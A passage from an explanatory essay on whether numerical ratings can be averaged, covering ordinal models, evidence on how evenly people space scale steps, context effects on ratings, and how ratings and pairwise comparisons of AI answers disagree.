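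|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.97 | B looks worse but is equal |
| 4.8 | 4.13 | B looks worse but is better |
| 5.2 | 4.32 | B looks equal but is better |

The averages go wrong because ratings can't exceed five stars. Viewers who dislike B lower its average, but those who love it can't raise it enough to compensate. Ordered probit avoids these errors in the simulation if it estimates a separate spread for each film, because we generated the utilities from a normal distribution.

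With real ratings, we don't know that the normal scale is the right one. In a blog post about the article, also called *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), Kruschke reports ratings of two films for which the two methods gave strong differences in opposite directions. Ordered probit fitted the ratings much better, which is a good reason to prefer it for predicting ratings. But a stretched version of the same model would fit equally well and might put the films in the other order. In the invented example, when B's mean is 4.8, a c of just over 0.2 at the bottom of the scale puts A ahead, in which case the ordinary average would have had the order right.

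In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) argue for ordinal regression in research on how people use computers. They reviewed 94 papers from the field's main conference in 2024. Of the 527 statistical tests whose assumptions they could classify, 319 relied on the size of the steps between categories. These included 154 tests that researchers often consider safe for ordinal data because they don't assume a normal distribution. For example, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test subtracts each person's two ratings before ranking the differences, so it treats a rise from one star to three as bigger than a rise from four to five. Only ten analyses in the sample used ordinal regression.

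Syiem and Velloso argue that ordinal regression detects effects better than tests based on ranks alone, without assuming equal steps between ratings. In their example, a new feature makes a virtual-reality system feel more immersive, and they assume it changes users' average response but not the spread of responses. Under that assumption, Bond and Lang's reversal can't happen. If some users love the feature and others get motion sickness, the spread changes too, and the order of the means again depends on the scale.

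### Which comparisons survive every stretching?

If the share of people below each level of utility is smaller in group A than in group B, A has the higher mean on every increasing scale. Economists say that A's distribution stochastically dominates B's. But we observe these shares only at the thresholds. A smaller share of the movers than of the control group was below each of the two thresholds, but the normal model still implied that the cumulative distributions cross at a higher level of utility.

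Medians are more robust than averages because stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle of each group. If groups A and B share the same thresholds, and A's median rating is four stars while B's is three, A has the higher median utility whatever the distributions. If both medians fall in the same category, we need a further assumption. Under the normal model, the median equals the mean, so the group with the higher estimated mean also has the higher median, and still does after any stretching. The movers therefore have the higher median on all of Bond and Lang's scales. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) uses median regression to compare medians in happiness data.

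But the median may not be what we care about. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that people may prefer Y to X because X occasionally fails catastrophically, even if X produces the better output more than half the time. Suppose 90% of X's stories have a utility of 6 and the rest have a utility of −100, while all of Y's have a utility of 5. X has the higher median, but a user who goes by average utility would choose Y.

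Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, found a simple test for averages. It asks whether any new set of increasing scores for the categories could reverse a result. Their decomposition, slightly rearranged, is

change in average = Σ (score of k + 1 − score of k) × (change in the share of people above k),

where the sum runs over every cut between adjacent categories k and k + 1. The gaps between the scores are always positive. If something raises the share of people above every cut, it therefore raises the average whatever the scores. If it raises some shares and lowers others, some set of scores reverses the result.

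In the housing experiment, moving raised the share above the lower cut by 11.4 percentage points and the share above the upper cut by 2.0, so no new scores can reverse the result. In the American income data, a one-unit rise in the logarithm of national income per person raised the share above the lower cut by 0.0254 but reduced the share above the upper cut by 0.0535. The average falls by 0.028 if the steps are equal, but rises if the lower step is more than 2.11 times the upper one.

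The same decomposition works for regressions. We can run a separate linear regression at each cut to estimate how a variable affects the share of people above it, then check whether all the coefficients have the same sign. Kaiser and Vendrik did this with 557,999 answers to a German survey that measured life satisfaction on an 11-point scale. Unemployment reduced the share of people above every cut, so no set of scores could reverse its effect. This held with or without control variables and whether or not the regressions compared people only with themselves at other times.

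Some other effects could be reversed, but usually only with very uneven steps. In the simplest comparison, each step had to be 24 times the one below it to reverse the benefit of income. The exception was the effect of living with children, which steps that grew by 14% were enough to reverse in the analysis that followed the same people and included all the controls. That effect was close to zero originally.

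Passing this test guarantees the order of average scores, but not of average utilities. Kaiser and Vendrik assume that people in the same category have the same average utility in both groups. This assumption fails under the normal model in Bond and Lang's first example, where the average utility of the "not too happy" people is −1.18 in A and −0.93 in B. Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals that depend on such differences highly speculative, because they come from parts of the distribution that the survey does not measure. That is true, but the survey data don't show that the differences are zero either.

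Bond and Lang give the example of actors, whose average income is relatively high although most of them earn very little. If we sorted incomes into three bands, actors could look poorer than a group with a lower average. Such errors are less likely with more categories, because people in the same category then differ less. Kaiser and Vendrik's test is therefore more convincing for an 11-point scale than for a three-point one, although people in the top category may still differ greatly.

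### Is every stretching equally credible?

Bond and Lang argue that the ratings give no reason to prefer a normal distribution to one as skewed as American wealth. Kaiser and Vendrik reply that some transformations imply that people answer in absurd ways. On a scale from 0 to 10, raising e to the power of each rating makes the step from 9 to 10 more than 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1, and 1.7 times as large as the whole distance from 0 to 9. Kaiser and Vendrik say equal steps are closer to how they answer such questions themselves, though they admit that they may not be typical.

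Bond and Lang's reversal of the trend in women's happiness has a similar problem. In their 2014 version, the transformation places every "very happy" person within 0.02 of the highest possible utility and 5% of people more than 250 below it. They concede that the resulting distribution is fairly skewed, but say it fits the data as well as the normal distribution does.

Kaiser and Vendrik also question the comparison with wealth. Each extra dollar seems to add less happiness as people get richer, so happiness should be less skewed towards the top than income is, and may even be skewed towards the bottom. The theorem also assumes that happiness has no limits, which they doubt because human biology varies only so much. Bond and Lang accept that two distributions with limits need not cross, but note that the curves in their own examples would cross even if happiness were spread evenly over a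 fixed range.

Agreeing on even one restriction would settle some of the disputes. Bond and Lang propose assuming that unhappiness varies far more than happiness, which allows us to stretch the bottom of the scale but not the top. They call this the "Tolstoy assumption", after a deliberate misreading of the opening of *Anna Karenina*. The findings that moving to a less poor area is beneficial and that disability is harmful would then hold under all the exponential transformations in the table. The finding that Americans became less happy as the country grew richer would remain in doubt, because stretching the bottom reverses it.

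Even moderate stretching greatly changes estimates of how much one thing matters compared with another. Assuming equal steps on the scale, Kaiser and Vendrik estimate that an unemployed German with an average income would need about €146,000 more household income to be as satisfied as someone who isn't unemployed. The figure falls to €93,000 if each step is about 1.5 times the one below it, and rises to €274,000 if each step is about 1.5 times the one above it. They consider both of these spacings plausible.

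## Do people treat the steps of a rating scale as equal?

Much of the dispute over averaging ratings would end if we knew that people treat the steps of the scale as equal. Ratings alone can't show this, so researchers have compared them with physical measurements, people's own descriptions of the scale, and their later behavior.

Oswald (2008), in *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function*, started from a puzzle about money. In surveys, extra income raises reported happiness less for richer people, and many researchers had taken this as proof that it raises happiness itself less. But reported happiness is R(y) = r(h(y)), where y is income, h turns income into happiness and r is the reporting function. Its curvature is

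R″(y) = r″(h) × h′(y)² + r′(h) × h″(y).

Surveys show that reported happiness levels off as income rises, but this could happen for either of two reasons. Happiness itself may level off, or people may become reluctant to approach the top of the scale as they get happier.

Oswald studied the shape of the reporting function using height, which can be measured. In 2007, 219 students at Warwick University marked how tall they felt, relative to their own gender, on a line from "very short" to "very tall". Researchers then measured their heights. A straight line fitted the relationship well in both groups, with a correlation of 0.85 among the 106 women and 0.81 among the 113 men, and neither group showed a detectable curve. When Oswald combined the groups, a slight bend appeared, but allowing for it barely improved the fit. The bend may come from combining people who judged their height by different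 standards, since the fitted lines predict a rating of 6.8 out of 10 for a woman of 172 cm and 4.6 for a man of the same height.

About a hundred people per group is too few to rule out a moderate curve, especially near the ends of the line, where few people fall. A more basic objection, which Oswald acknowledges, is that height has an agreed unit and happiness has none. Bond and Lang argue that happiness has no numerical value until someone chooses a scale for it. The students' marks were evenly spaced relative to height in centimetres, a unit they had used all their lives, so the study shows that people can report in equal steps when they already know the unit.

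### How uneven do people say their steps are?

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, asked people about the steps of a life-satisfaction scale directly. They summarise the answers in a number, C, which is the standard deviation of the steps divided by the largest value it could have. If a scale has K categories and its steps add up to 1, then

C = (standard deviation of the steps) × (K − 1)/√(K − 2).

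C is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. On a five-star scale, C is 0.2 if one step is twice as large as each of the other three. C measures only how uneven the steps are, so it doesn't depend on which step is the large one.

In April 2026, 578 adults in the US and 549 in the UK rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They then saw a line with 0 and 10 fixed at its ends and a slider for each number in between. They were asked to arrange the sliders so that the distances matched how they had interpreted the scale when they answered. To show that they understood, they also had to reproduce a given pattern with a larger gap between 3 and 4 than between 7 and 8.

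The sliders started in random positions, which allowed Kaiser and Lepinteur to correct for laziness. Someone who finds the task tedious may stop before a slider reaches the intended place, so that

final position = (1 − λ) × intended position + λ × starting position.

The more closely a person's final positions follow the random starting ones, the larger λ must be. Once we have estimated λ, we can work out the intended positions. The researchers also asked anyone with a C below 0.1 whether they had meant the steps to be equal, and set C to 0 for those who said yes.

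Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the average C was 0.174, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.161 to 0.187. Other combinations of checks and corrections gave averages between 0.149 and 0.198. About 36% of people said they wanted equal steps. Roughly another third had a C below 0.2, and very few had a C above 0.5.

The average C of 0.174 is a larger departure from equal steps than Kaiser and Lepinteur suggest when they call the steps mildly uneven. On an 11-point scale, C is about 0.17 if each step is 20% larger than the one below it, which makes the step from 9 to 10 about five times the step from 0 to 1. Sliders left in random positions would have an average C of only about 0.3. If 36% of people have a C of 0, the rest must average about 0.27.

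However, some of that unevenness probably comes from careless placement of the sliders. C can't be negative, so a person who intends equal steps but places the sliders imprecisely will always seem to have uneven ones. For the same reason, a confidence interval that excludes 0 is weak evidence against perfectly equal steps, though Kaiser and Lepinteur reject them on that basis.

They compared the slider task with three other methods:

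| Method | What people did | People | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prompting | Rated their life satisfaction, some of them after an instruction to treat the steps as equal | 584 | 0.119 |
| Reported jumps | Stated how large each step on the scale seemed | 508 | 0.124 |
| Height | Rated their height from 0 to 10, then gave the actual figure | 1,147 in 2024; 976 in 2026 | 0.137; 0.140 |
| Weight | Did the same for their weight | 1,147 in 2024; 976 in 2026 | 0.171; 0.235 |

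Linear prompting matches the answers of two groups. Suppose 30% of the people without the instruction answer 6 or lower, and 30% of those with it answer 6.4 or lower on a continuous scale. An ordinary 6 then corresponds to 6.4 on an evenly spaced scale. Doing this for every answer gives the size of every step. For height, the size of the step from 6 to 7 is the difference in average height between people who answered 6 and those who answered 7.

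Most of these estimates are lower than the one from the slider task, but they don't all measure the same thing. Prompting, height and weight each yield one set of steps for a whole group, in which one person's wide step can cancel another's narrow one. We should therefore expect a lower C from them even if individuals are as uneven as the slider task suggests. Characteristics such as age, income and education explained less than 6% of the variation in C, so such cancelling seems likely. It helps when we average thousands of answers, but not when we interpret a single reader's ratings.

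### Does a person's account of their steps show how they answered?

People may not have had a spacing in mind when they rated their lives. If so, they invented one for the slider task, and equal steps are the easiest to invent. The practice pattern could instead have pushed them toward uneven steps by suggesting that these were normal.

Linear prompting avoids this problem because it compares the ratings themselves, but it works only if people follow the instruction. If everyone ignored it, the two groups would answer alike, and the ordinary scale would look evenly spaced even if its steps were unequal.

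A distance on a screen is also a report, with its own reporting function. Suppose the step from 9 to 10 is really twice the step from 4 to 5 for some person, but they compress large differences when they show them as distances. They might space the sliders evenly, and we would wrongly conclude that their scale was even. The argument that an unknown reporting function hides the gaps between ratings therefore applies to the sliders too.

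Suppes and Winet might reply that a person's comparisons of gaps are the basic data from which we construct a utility scale. On this view, if someone sincerely judges the step from 3 to 4 equal to the step from 7 to 8, there is no further fact about their preference intensity that could make the judgement wrong. The slider task is then a rough version of Suppes and Winet's method, with life-satisfaction scores in place of stories. Its results can still be wrong if people misremember how they answered or place the sliders carelessly, but better surveys could reduce those errors.

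### How many published findings depend on equal steps?

Kaiser and Lepinteur then asked how much this unevenness matters. They reran 1,610 regressions from 73 papers on wellbeing in leading economics journals. For each of 28,522 coefficients, they calculated the smallest C that would reverse its sign.

As Kaiser and Vendrik showed, no spacing can reverse an effect that changes the share of people above every cut in the same direction. Otherwise the smallest C is

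C = |average effect across the cuts| / (√(K − 2) × standard deviation of the effects across the cuts),

as long as this doesn't require a negative step. Results are therefore fragile when the average effect is small or when the effects at different cuts vary widely.

In the American data on national income and happiness, the effects at the two cuts were 0.0254 and −0.0535. Their average is −0.014 and their standard deviation is 0.039, so the smallest C that reverses the result is 0.36, twice the average from the slider task.

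About 60% of the coefficients can change sign under some spacing, but only about 25% can if C is no higher than 0.15 to 0.20, which Kaiser and Lepinteur consider the plausible range. Even 25% overstates the danger, because the calculation allows a different spacing for every coefficient, while each person in a survey answered with only one. Most of the coefficients also belong to control variables that the papers didn't print, and many were already statistically indistinguishable from zero.

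Almost none of the statistically significant results that the papers discuss in their text change sign under plausible spacing. However, about 85% of the results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 can lose significance, while those with p-values below 0.001 almost never do.

These calculations give new scores to the categories, so they don't address differences between people who give the same answer. To check how much such differences matter, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people to give a whole-number answer and then mark their exact position on a continuous scale. Regressions gave nearly identical results with either measure. This is reassuring about the middle of the scale, but the continuous scale also stops at 10, so it can't show how far apart the most satisfied people are.

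### Why are comparisons of size more fragile?

The sign of an effect shows only whether something makes people more or less satisfied. Preference intensity depends on the ratio of one utility difference to another, so ratios of effects are the most important results for measuring it. Uneven steps on the rating scale also change these ratios most easily.

Kaiser and Lepinteur examined nine studies that estimated the effects of both unemployment and income. The ratio of the unemployment effect to the effect of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income ranged, on average, from about −2 to −5 under plausible spacings of the scale's steps. The same answers are therefore compatible with unemployment being anywhere from about two to five times as bad as that rise in income is good.

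They also analysed a Gallup survey of 1.2 million Americans. Unemployment lowers life satisfaction and income raises it, however the steps are spaced. If the steps are equal, someone with the median income of $54,000 would need an extra $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed. If C can be as high as 0.2, the figure could be from $186,000 to $312,000.

Oswald had thought that ratios like these did not depend on the spacing of the steps. This holds for two small changes that start from the same level of happiness, because the reporting function multiplies both effects by the same slope, r′(h), which cancels when we divide one by the other. But a regression combines people at many levels of happiness. If unemployment mostly moves people between 3 and 5 while income mostly moves people between 6 and 8, the two effects cover different steps, and their ratio depends on how large those steps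 are. The ratio stays the same under every spacing only if it is the same at every cut.

The same thing can happen with one reader's ratings. The user who gave story A two stars, B four and C five seems to prefer B to A twice as strongly as C to B. But if the four steps of this user's scale, from bottom to top, are in the proportions 3, 2, 2 and 4, then the step from two stars to four is 2 + 2 and the step from four to five is 4, so the two preferences are equally strong. This scale's unevenness measure C is 0.174, exactly the average in the slider task. So an average amount of unevenness can remove the whole difference in intensity that the stars seem to show.

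### Does later behaviour show that the steps are equal?

If a reported feeling predicts what people do, the size of the change in behaviour might show the size of the change in feeling. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested this with surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia, in one case for 34 years. The surveys asked how satisfied people were with their home, partner, job and health. Kaiser and Oswald then looked at who moved house, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital the following year.

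A single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of economic and social variables, including income, education and marital status, in 9 of 12 comparisons. As satisfaction rose, the chance of leaving fell in a nearly straight line, though usually a little faster at the bottom of the scale. The pattern held when the researchers compared people only with themselves in other years. The clearest exception was separation in Britain, where the line was noticeably curved.

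These results are strong evidence that the scores carry information. They are weaker evidence of equal steps, because the relationship between scores and behaviour depends on two unknown functions. One turns satisfaction into a score, and the other turns satisfaction into a chance of leaving. If both curve in the same way, plotting behaviour against scores still gives a straight line. Suppose the score is the square root of satisfaction, and the chance of leaving falls in proportion to that square root. The line would be straight even though each step up the scale represented a larger increase in satisfaction than the one before. Kaiser and Oswald's formal model implies only that people become less likely to leave as they become more satisfied.

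The assumed link between satisfaction and choice matters here too. Suppose that across five successive scores, the chance of moving house falls in equal steps: 25%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. If satisfaction has a linear effect on the log-odds of moving, as utility does on the log-odds of a choice in the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in satisfaction between the top two scores is 2.6 times the difference between the bottom two.

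In Kaiser and Oswald's favour, it would be a strange coincidence if several kinds of behaviour in three countries all curved by just the amount needed to hide a curve in the reporting function. But it would be less strange than it looks, because moving house, leaving a partner and changing jobs all involve putting up with something until it is bad enough to justify the trouble of leaving, so their curves could easily have a similar shape.

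Bond and Lang add that the scale may depend on which behaviour we use to set it. Assuming that happiness has a linear effect on suicide would give us one set of step sizes, and assuming the same about some other outcome might give us another. They also point out that school test scores predict wages and employment, yet nobody concludes that equal differences in scores are equal differences in achievement.

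### Do people have a reason to use equal steps?

*A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (Plant, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect people to treat the steps as equal. It starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that people in conversation generally cooperate to be understood. Someone who answers "7 out of 10" wants the listener to know how they feel, but nobody has told either of them what a 7 means, so the speaker has to guess how others use the scale and use it the same way.

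The economist Thomas Schelling studied problems of this kind by asking students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Plant thinks the equivalent for a rating scale is to have the ends stand for the most extreme feelings people realistically have and to space the other numbers evenly between them. People already use evenly spaced scales for height and weight. Someone who privately used wider steps near the ends could not expect a listener to guess how much wider they were.

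Plant grants that this doesn't prove that people use equal steps. It does put some of the burden on anyone who proposes a particular uneven scale to explain how people came to share it. But an uneven scale can be easy to guess too. For example, a reader might give 8 out of 10 to a story that is better than 80% of those they have read. A listener could easily understand that rule, yet its steps would be narrower in utility at levels of quality where stories are common and wider where they are rare.

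The argument also assumes that speaker and listener already agree on what counts as an equal difference in feeling. Plant says that happiness is a quantity because people can be more or less happy, but this shows only that happiness can be ordered. Two people could both try to use equal steps and still disagree about which steps are equal.

Plant reviews other evidence for equal steps. In a 1991 study, Bernard van Praag asked people to place labels from "very bad" to "very good" on a line from 1 to 1,000, and they spaced the labels roughly evenly. This shows how people turn words into numbers, but not how far apart the feelings behind the words are.

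In another study, Alan Krueger and David Schkade asked people about their mood twice, two weeks apart, and the scores changed by similar amounts at every level of mood. If a 10 stood for a thousand times as much happiness as a 7, the same change in happiness would hardly move the score of a person near the top. The result counts against very uneven scales, but it assumes that the actual moods of happy and unhappy people vary by the same amount, much as ordered probit often assumes that readers disagree equally about every story.

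Ordinary regression, which treats the steps of a rating scale as equal, gives much the same results as ordered probit, which doesn't (Ferrer-i-Carbonell and Frijters, 2004). Economists have often relied on this finding, but it doesn't test whether the steps are equal. Fabian and colleagues (2024) show that the two methods rest on closely related assumptions. Ordered probit chooses thresholds that make latent satisfaction normally distributed. If the reported scores already follow a normal distribution, those thresholds will be evenly spaced, however people use the scale.

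### Do these results apply to ratings of AI-written stories?

Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, expects the argument about cooperation to apply to ratings of films and products as well as happiness, but leaves this to further research. Kaiser and Lepinteur are also cautious about their experiments, which cover one type of wellbeing scale and don't establish which of its steps are wide.

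Their use of height and weight depends on people spacing their answers in much the same way whatever they are rating. They cite recent evidence that people do this, and if so, the results should extend to stories. But their own estimates were higher for weight than for height in both surveys, so the spacing may depend on what is being rated, even when the same people answer.

Kaiser and Lepinteur also reanalysed 16 papers that used rating scales for things other than wellbeing. Uneven steps could reverse the signs of 56% of coefficients on attitudes to risk, 58% on trust and 44% on political preferences, compared with 41% for wellbeing in the same journals. Uneven steps would therefore be about as serious a problem for those scales, but we can't tell from this whether people's steps on them are as even as they seem to be for life satisfaction.

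People may space the steps differently when they rate stories than when they rate their own lives. A paid rater may score hundreds of stories in a row, often using five categories instead of eleven, with written instructions for each category. Those instructions can make the steps uneven. If a guideline reserves one star for stories that break a rule and divides the rest by quality, the step from one star to two mainly reflects rule-breaking rather than quality.

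Conventions can do the same. Suppose users of a story site know that anything below four stars looks like a complaint. A user who wants to be understood will give four or five stars to every acceptable story and use the lower three ratings for different degrees of failure. By Plant's own reasoning, this is the cooperative way to answer, even if it squeezes a wide range of enjoyment into the top two categories. Researchers could easily repeat the slider task with such users by asking them to arrange the five ratings on a line right after rating a set of stories.

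## Does a rating mean the same across people and occasions?

If a person's reporting function changes between ratings, the ratings may not preserve even the order of their preferences. Suppose a reader's utility is 3 for story A and 2.5 for story B. On Monday the reader starts at one star and adds another at utilities of 2, 4, 6 and 8, so A gets two stars. By Friday the reader has become more generous and adds stars at −2, 0, 2 and 4, so B gets four. The reader prefers A but has given B twice as many stars. Evidence that people space their categories evenly doesn't rule out this reversal, because the spacing is even on both days. The reversal can also happen on a single day if a strict reader rates A and a generous one rates B.

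### How do other items change a rating?

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed an influential account of how ratings depend on context, called range-frequency theory. It holds that people judge an item against the other items they have in mind, in two ways. The range value, R, is how far the item lies along the way from the worst item to the best. The frequency value, F, is the share of the other items that it beats. The judgement is a weighted average of the two:

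J = w × R + (1 − w) × F.

Suppose w is ½ and a reader turns J into stars by multiplying it by 4 and adding 1. Here are the ratings of two stories, one of which the reader meets in two different sets:

| Story's utility | Utilities in the set | R | F | J | Stars before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 1.9 |
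| 8 | 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.550 | 3.2 |

The story with a utility of 6 loses almost two stars when it appears among better stories. It also gets a higher rating in the weaker set than the better story gets in the stronger set. Within either set, the ratings keep the stories in order of utility, because R and F both rise with utility. However, the gaps between ratings can misrepresent the gaps in utility. In the first set, the step in utility from 6 to 10 is twice the step from 4 to 6, but J rises only 1.4 times as much.

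If people judged by rank alone, the average rating would not depend on a set's quality, because F always averages ½. *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* applies the theory to students' satisfaction with things like how long they wait for feedback. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* applies it to pay, and cites supporting studies of wages, tips, personalities and the sweetness of drinks.

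Ratings of synthetic speech show a similar effect. In a large listening test, everyone heard samples from 187 systems, and nobody gave the lowest rating to any sample from the best 11. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) reports a new test in which listeners heard only those 11 systems, and many samples got the lowest rating. Most ratings still stayed near the top, so listeners kept some sense of absolute quality and didn't simply stretch their ratings to fill the scale.

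Ratings can also depend on the medium. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that people's ratings of different AI responses were closer together when they heard the responses than when they read them. A gap that would be close to a tie in text may therefore reflect a clear preference in audio. Ratings stayed stable as the sessions went on, even though people worked faster.

These ratings may have shifted because utility changed, rather than the reporting function. A drink may really taste less sweet after a sweeter one, and a worker may really be less satisfied with a wage after learning what colleagues earn. The ratings would then reflect the change correctly. The speech result is harder to explain this way, because a sample that sounded good among 187 systems probably doesn't sound terrible among 11. Either explanation is plausible for stories.

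### Do people repeat their own ratings?

When a person rates the same item twice, differences between items can't explain a change in the rating, but both explanations remain possible. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated, and in 136 of them the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54.

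Both examples come from 44 cases in which the exchanges were identical. The average gap in these cases was 35 points, but Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases with gaps of at least 15, so the average is weak evidence of how much people usually vary.

They conclude that in 25 of the 44 cases people had no real preference to report, and that in 14 others people constructed one on the spot. That is plausible for a greeting. But someone who always finds the greeting perfectly adequate might rate it 50 one day, meaning "nothing special", and 100 another, meaning "nothing wrong". Repeating one item can't show whether the person lacked a stable preference or only the reporting function changed. Repeating several items can help. If all of a person's ratings rise together, the person has probably become more generous. If the items change order, a shift in the reporting function can't be the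 whole explanation, because an increasing function never reverses an order.

Ratings also vary with wording. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request worded differently.

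Averaging won't remove this variation if it is systematic. The more consistent half of people rated the requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of the 13-point difference may be a ceiling effect, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

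Comparisons don't use a scale, so changes in scale use can't explain why people reverse them. Yet people do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI answers in two sessions and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 cases. If a person picks their usual favourite with probability p each time, independently, they make the same choice twice with probability

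p² + (1 − p)².

This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8, so if all the pairs were equally difficult, people would have picked their usual favourite about 80% of the time. People were consistent 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better, but with so few cases this difference could easily be due to chance.

Experts were more consistent. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists in Chinese painting compare pairs of paintings, and secretly repeated 30 pairs for each specialist. The specialists gave the same answer to repeated pairs between 78% and 93% of the time. Memory may explain some of this consistency, since a pair could come back after only ten others.

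### Do ratings agree with direct comparisons?

If people compared two items by scoring each in their heads and picking the higher, asking for scores would produce the same order as asking for comparisons, and just as reliably. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) tested this in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In each experiment, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to compare items or to give each one a number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error, the average result of breaking it with a coin toss.

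| Task | Errors in direct comparisons | Errors in converted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so "errors" there are disagreements between workers. Direct comparisons had fewer errors in six of the seven experiments, and workers finished them faster in all seven. Several of the differences are small, but they are large for circles and piano notes. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't generally compare things by scoring them first.

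A later test supports this. In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) used six of the experiments to check whether each item had the same chance of beating each other item in both kinds of data. They measured the overall difference in win rates, then repeatedly shuffled the answers between the two groups to see how large a difference chance would produce. The p-value was 0.003, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

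However, this result could occur even if ratings and comparisons put items in the same order. If ratings are just noisier, the better item's win rate might fall from 90% with comparisons to 80% with ratings. The test would detect this difference even though the better item still usually wins, and the Bradley-Terry score gap would shrink from 2.2 to 1.4. The way researchers ask the question can therefore change how strong a preference appears without changing the order.

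For AI answers, the best-known study is by Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons of the same answers, and reported that the two disagreed about 60% of the time. The human data, covering 500 comparisons, break down as follows:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods favour the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both methods call the answers equal | 13.3% |
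| One method calls them equal and the other does not | 45.0% |
| The methods favour opposite answers | 14.2% |

So most of the disagreements involve a tie under one method, which doesn't necessarily mean the person is indifferent. Reversals are much rarer, though they make up a third of the cases in which both methods produced a winner.

Disagreement between people may account for much of the remaining mismatch between ratings and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues measured how well one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called the answers equal. Agreement between people was 62.7%, and agreement between ratings and comparisons, scored the same way, was 63.1%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the two methods seem to disagree no more than people using the same method do.

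Another of their results is harder to attribute to noise. They trained one reward model on an AI system's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the chosen answers by comparing them with a reference system's answers, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were about 4 and 5 points respectively. People may therefore value somewhat different qualities when they rate than when they compare. In one example, people who compared two answers favoured the denser one, while people who rated that answer marked it down for its density.

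The painting study gives a cleaner comparison because the same experts used both methods on the same paintings. They rated each painting from 1 to 5, rested for two days and then compared pairs. When Zhao and colleagues turned the ratings into comparisons, all five experts in a group agreed on 28.7% of pairs. When the experts compared pairs directly, all five agreed on 42.4%. Ties between ratings probably explain some of this difference. The experts also spent about 108 hours on the comparisons and only 7 on the ratings, and they already knew the paintings when they started comparing them.

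Language models used as judges have the same problem. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that every model tested gave scores that often conflicted with its own direct comparisons of answers, especially when the answers were hard to tell apart.

### Can we put different people on the same scale?

The painting experts also differed widely in how they used the scale. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of paintings to which they gave a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. They had all seen reference paintings for each level of the scale and could look at them again at any time. Each expert rated only one of three categories of paintings, so some of the variation may come from the paintings themselves, but that could hardly explain the width of the second range.

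A common correction is to subtract each person's average rating, which removes a constant shift. If one reader gives three stories 3, 4 and 5 stars and another gives the same stories 1, 2 and 3, both sets of ratings become −1, 0 and 1. Dividing by each person's standard deviation also removes differences in how widely they spread their ratings.

This correction works if one person's scale is a shifted and stretched version of another's, and if everyone rates equally good items. If the second reader had read worse stories, the correction would erase a real difference. It also requires enough ratings per person. Suppose papers vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and a conference reviewer rates four of them. The average quality of those four will typically differ from the overall average by half a point by chance, and the correction will remove that difference as if it came from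 the reviewer's leniency or strictness. The machine-learning researcher John Langford, who helped run a major conference in 2012, reported that adjusting reviewers' scores generally did significant harm.

The relationship between two people's ratings may not be linear either. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine two reviewers who score papers from 0 to 1. The first reviewer's 0.2 means the same as the second's 0.1, but the first's 0.3 means the same as the second's 0.9. The straight line through both pairs would convert the first reviewer's 0.4 to 1.7, which is off the scale.

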